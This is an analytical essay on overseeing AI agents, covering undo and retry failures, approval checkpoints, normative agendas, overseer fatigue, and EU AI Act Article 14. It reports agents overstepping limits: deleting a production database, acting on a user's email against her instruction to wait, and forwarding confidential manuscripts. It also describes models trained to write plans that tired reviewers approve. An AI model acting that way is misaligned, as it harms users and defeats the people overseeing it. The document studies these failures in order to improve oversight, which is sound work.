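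*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a fault in which an agent charges a customer $1,200 and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it charges the customer twice.

Agents completed 83.54% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.72% of the tasks they could normally complete. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53.33% of trials. The main test used two small open models, but newer commercial models also recovered less often than they completed tasks under normal conditions.

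The best remedy was a unique label on each request, which lets the service recognize a repeat and ignore it. Where the service supported such labels, recovery was 100% with no duplicates. But only three of the 12 tasks used such a service, so the overall recovery rate rose from 42.77% to just 53.49%. Like Railway's deletion delay, this remedy depends on the service the agent calls.

Restoring an old state can cause the same kind of duplication. If a checkpoint dates from before a payment, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that demonstrated such double payments. A program can prevent them by keeping a separate list of actions that have already left the system. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses a related mismatch, between the agent's record and its files, by restoring both together. It also keeps notes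 on the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a compensation system that logs each call and looks up the action that reverses it. If the system finds none, it assumes the call had no side effects. This assumption is reasonable for a search but wrong for an email, which has no reversing action because its effect is permanent.

Who decides to undo also matters. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested YoloFS, which shows an agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it reverse them. In the 102 tasks with hidden harm, the agent reversed something in 66, and about three of those ended badly. It never used undo in the other 36, and 33 of those ended badly. Undo is therefore little use when the agent doesn't notice anything wrong.

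On the larger set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval. Undo can't recall a credential that has already been sent, which explains why it didn't help there. This doesn't explain why the harm rate would be higher with undo, but a difference that small could be chance.

*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system that keeps the agent that did the work from repairing it, as Vanlightly recommended. STRATUS gives an undo agent a list of everything the first agent did, and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep or reverse the work. If the measure doesn't detect the harm, a silent error could still pass as a success.

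### Three changes to the time budget

The developer in the first worked example needed 20 seconds to stop a deletion that became final after 15. Each kind of safeguard changes a different part of her problem:

| Safeguard | Change in her case | Main cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | A decision takes about 3 seconds, and the call waits for it | Processing time and false blocks | Actions that look authorized |
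| Added delay | The window grows from 15 seconds to, say, 48 hours | Slower work and out-of-date approvals | Errors that nobody hears about |
| Undo | An hourly backup limits the loss to one hour of records | Preparation for every tool | Anything that has left the system |

Delay and undo overlap, because a complete snapshot lengthens the veto window just as soft deletion does. A partial backup or a compensating action instead reduces the harm that remains after the window has closed.

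A company can combine automatic checks, delays and undo. If the check missed 17% of harmful actions, a person caught half of those during the delay, and undo fully repaired 90% of the rest, fewer than one harmful action in 100 would do lasting damage.

That calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a silent error can make them all fail at once. In the J. Lee case, a check might have allowed the request because the name matched. Unless someone knew it was the wrong account, nobody would have objected during a delay or restored the account afterwards.

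The delay and the undo don't apply to emails that leave immediately, so the full 17% would get through. Holding emails for ten minutes would give a person a chance to catch some of that 17%, if she reads the outbox.

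## Legal and philosophical arguments about where oversight belongs

How much of an agent's work people should check depends partly on how well they check it, and partly on the purpose of delegation and who should be accountable when it goes wrong. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether people should put their effort into overseeing the agent before it runs, while it runs or afterwards.

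### Rules beforehand, inspection afterwards

Baum and colleagues argue that both obvious ways of overseeing an agent fail, because a user who reviews every action loses the benefit of delegating, while one who reviews only the overall pattern learns of the harm after it has built up.

Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Over a week, it declines meetings for reasons that each look sensible, such as a full slot or a minor topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision. The head would object to that pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal. The agent also forwards unpublished manuscripts about half a dozen times, each time for a plausible reason, until confidential work has spread further than she would allow.

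Baum and colleagues want her to write a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. It covers what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Her agenda might forbid the agent from sending unpublished work outside the group, rank students above journalists, and require the agent to ask before it declines the same student twice. She later reads what the agent did and revises the agenda. This puts most of her effort into planning, teaching and learning, three of Sheridan's five functions.

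She doesn't have to foresee everything. She may learn from the week's refusals that she cares more about mentoring than she wrote down, and she can include that in the next version of the agenda.

The first half of their argument is too strong for a slow agent. Suppose the agent handles 36 items an hour, and the head needs 20 seconds to review each one but 3 minutes to deal with it herself. Reviewing all 36 takes her 12 minutes, while dealing with them herself would take 108. She still saves most of her time, though she may not read the thirtieth item as carefully as the first.

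The second half depends on what can be undone. When she discovers the pattern on Friday, she can still rebook most of the students, but she can't recall the manuscripts. For the manuscripts, either the right rule has to be in place before the first email goes out, or something has to hold the email until she has seen it.

### Why they keep intervention during the run

An agenda will always have gaps, so Baum and colleagues also let a person intervene during the run. The agenda sets the conditions for intervening, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation, uncertainty above a set level, or signs that the agent's behavior is drifting. The person therefore intervenes on terms she chose in advance, when she had time to think.

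This is management by exception with better preparation, but an agent that is confidently wrong still won't report uncertainty. Baum and colleagues want software outside the agent to apply many of these conditions. That helps if someone has thought to measure the right thing, such as how often the agent has turned a student away.

The rules also need enforcing. Summer Yue told her email agent not to act until she said so, but nothing outside the agent made it wait. Baum and colleagues would not count an instruction like that as working oversight. They also argue that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until it can be made to follow an agenda that people can inspect and revise. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems don't meet this standard.

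Critics could object that this paperwork creates an illusion of control, because a company could write an agenda and file inspection reports without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept this risk but respond that an agenda has to give reasons that others can question, that inspection has to compare those reasons with what the agent did over time, and that the person in charge must answer for the result even if she completed all the forms. They say these requirements make the illusion possible to identify but don't prevent it.

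That is a fair answer for an outsider who can compare the agenda with the logs, but it helps less when a user's own rules give her false confidence, as may have happened in Yan's experiment. Participants in that experiment wrote their rules for one simulated day, though, so it didn't test the repeated revision that Baum and colleagues rely on.

### Protecting the overseer's judgment

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi are more concerned that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to do her own work while judging a fast stream of plans, tool calls and results. The more the agent does, the less she practices the work herself, and the less able she is to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

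They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts her approval as a success and trains the next model on it, the model learns to write plans that tired people approve. She then has worse material to judge, and her approvals become even less informative.

Approval fatigue has some evidence behind it, though it can't explain most of the misses by Anthropic's testers. The evidence for the slower loss of skill is less direct. Much of it comes from older automation and from other uses of AI, including an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, so it may not apply to an engineer who has supervised a coding agent for two years. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it in supervisors of agents.

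Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose changes to both software and working conditions. Software could have users record their own view before they see the agent's. A developer who has written down that about 300 records should change is more likely to question a list of 10,000. Software could also group related changes for review, or prompt the user to state the assumption behind a high-stakes approval. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have people regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding output alone. The person who approves an action should not be the one who benefits from it, though someone working alone would find this rule hard to follow.

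A company could also track whether people's reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same. The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the prompt open while she does something else.

### Where the two papers differ

Both papers argue that a person cannot protect herself by approving a long series of actions one at a time. They also recommend setting limits in advance, saving human attention for the decisions that need it, and later comparing the agent's account with what it did.

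Baum and colleagues would probably spend a company's oversight time differently from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi. If a team had ten hours a week to oversee an agent that handles refunds, Baum and colleagues would use most of that time to write the refund rules, make software enforce them and read the week's decisions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would devote more of it to the reviewers, who might process some refunds by hand, take turns reviewing and check cases with planted errors.

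The first plan protects better against a sudden irreversible loss, because even a well-rested reviewer is too slow to stop a nine-second deletion. The second helps more with a bad decision that looks reasonable. But the first also depends on the second. Writing a good agenda and spotting a bad pattern both take knowledge of the work, and if Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are right, that knowledge fades in someone who only supervises. Baum and colleagues treat the overseer's time and attention as a precondition that their framework can't supply by itself.

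### Approval at a few defined points

A third position keeps human approval but reserves it for a small number of actions. Under Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, for example, organizations should define approval checkpoints triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and limits that the user has set. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, similarly asks for approval before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

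The main argument for requiring approval before an agent acts is that it can protect against an irreversible action that would finish before anybody could object. The agent doesn't have to stop all its work while it waits, since a program can hold only the steps that depend on the decision.

Reserving approval for irreversible actions would also reduce the number of prompts. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, a job of 1,000 calls would produce about 8 prompts, which a person can plausibly read with care. The same job would produce 158 prompts at the rate in Amazon's Kiro sample.

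She might not, because nearly all of the 8 will be legitimate, and radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. The program also has to pick the right 8. A list of commands can catch a payment or a sent email, but "unusual behavior" needs a detector, which might miss the disabling of the wrong J. Lee's account because that looks ordinary. The four triggers are therefore not equally dependable.

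Some supporters would relax the approvals as an agent proves reliable, but this requires a longer record than it may seem. If an agent makes 300 irreversible changes without a known mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, assuming someone would have noticed any mistake.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit its risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

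- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Most of this is compatible with management by exception, because people must be able to step in but don't have to approve each action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

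Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which are certain safety-related products and systems intended for listed uses, such as education or the administration of justice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk, but not ordinary coding agents. The agents that deleted PocketOS's database and Yue's email were therefore probably outside Article 14, even where an agent's mistake was irreversible.

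The duty also doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set later dates for the high-risk rules, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to those embedded in products from August 2, 2028.

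Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. If an agent's developer replaces the underlying model every few months, whether the rules apply will depend largely on whether such a replacement counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

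The Act has no separate legal definition of agents. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. The Omnibus does mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for organizations that want to assess AI systems.

### Are stop buttons and rollbacks enough?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that these tools suit systems that act at superhuman speed. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent faces a new situation. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. They argue that Article 14 assumes both that people can understand an agent's behavior as it happens and that halting or reversing it is technically feasible.

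Their point about kill switches applies only to automatic ones. A person with a stop button doesn't need a list of triggering events, but she does need time. Article 14 sets no minimum, whereas British nuclear inspectors start from a minimum of about 30 minutes. A working button that is always pressed too late would satisfy a narrow reading of the stop requirement, but it would fit badly with the demand for *effective* oversight, especially if effectiveness means fewer and less severe harms, as Gaube and colleagues propose.

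The article allows better designs. Providers can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, and a hold before every irreversible action could be one of them. A provider could also put the stop control outside the agent, as Singapore's regulator recommended in a case study of OpenClaw. Reaching "a safe state" also requires more than a halt, because an agent stopped halfway through moving customer records may leave them in an unsafe state.

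Lawyers also disagree about how much the company using the system has to do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must design oversight measures, but that the Act doesn't clearly oblige their customers to implement complex ones. Baum and colleagues point to the customer's duties to assign competent people and to take measures to follow the provider's instructions, and suggest that these could include writing an agenda. In practice, what the customer must do may depend on how specific the provider's instructions are. "Hold all rejections for one hour" is definite enough to follow, while "ensure appropriate oversight" leaves the customer's duty open to dispute.

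### Responsibility without time to act

Suppose a recruitment agent sends 400 rejections in a minute, and the company has assigned a personnel employee to oversee it. She needs 30 seconds to see that the agent has misread a degree requirement and press stop, and by then it has sent 200 rejections. Because the company's records show a trained person on duty with a working stop button, it would be easy to conclude that she failed.

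Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but meeting these requirements would not have given her another 30 seconds.

Baum and colleagues separate responsibility from blame with a concept they call *strict moral answerability*. The person in charge owes an explanation to those the agent has harmed, even if she did nothing wrong. She may be able to justify her rules, or admit a gap she couldn't reasonably have known about. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither.

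The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected to this kind of view, arguing that people can't be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that the opportunity may have come earlier, when the person could have taken precautions. On this view, a supervisor has to explain what she arranged in the weeks before the harm, rather than why she didn't react within nine seconds.

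The reply works well for someone who chose the rules. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane could be asked how he stored and checked his access token, and Railway could be asked why its interface deleted volumes immediately. Baum and colleagues don't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide, so one party's answer doesn't excuse the other. They leave open who should pay compensation.

It works less well for the employee in personnel. If her employer chose the agent and its supplier set the sending speed, she had no say before the run and no time to intervene during it. By Kiener's reasoning, whoever could have added a delay owes the explanation. Baum and colleagues recognize that employers may restrict what an overseer can write into the agenda, but they leave for later work the cases where the person in charge is really an institution. Those cases include a large share of the workplaces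 where the problem will arise. The distinction between answering for an action and being blamed for it may also be hard to preserve in a disciplinary meeting.

### Which premises are empirical

Several of these arguments rest on claims that experiments could test.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People miss most dangers when approving single actions | Both papers | Strong for paid testers, missing for engineers on their own systems |
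| Reading logs afterwards reveals harmful patterns | Baum and colleagues | Thin; people often accept wrong answers even with a clear log |
| Supervising agents erodes skill over months or years | Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi | Mostly indirect |
| People examine a few important requests more carefully than many routine ones | Supporters of defined approval points | Untested where real danger is rare |
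| People can halt or reverse an agent in time | Article 14, as Gardhouse and colleagues read it | Depends on the action and the service |

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), the evidence is so uneven because most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their own work. Baum and colleagues also list open questions about their proposal, including how people write agendas in practice and how many logs they can inspect before their attention lapses.

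A company with many similar teams could compare the two papers' approaches. It could randomly assign some teams to spend two hours a week on rules and inspection, and others to spend the same time on practice and rotation. After six months, it could plant the same harmless errors in both groups' work, including errors too fast for anyone to stop by hand, and count how many got through.

No such trial could settle whether somebody should have to answer for a harm that was nobody's fault, or whether a person should decide whether to reject a job applicant even if software makes fewer mistakes. The applicant may reasonably want both a correct decision and someone who can explain it to her.
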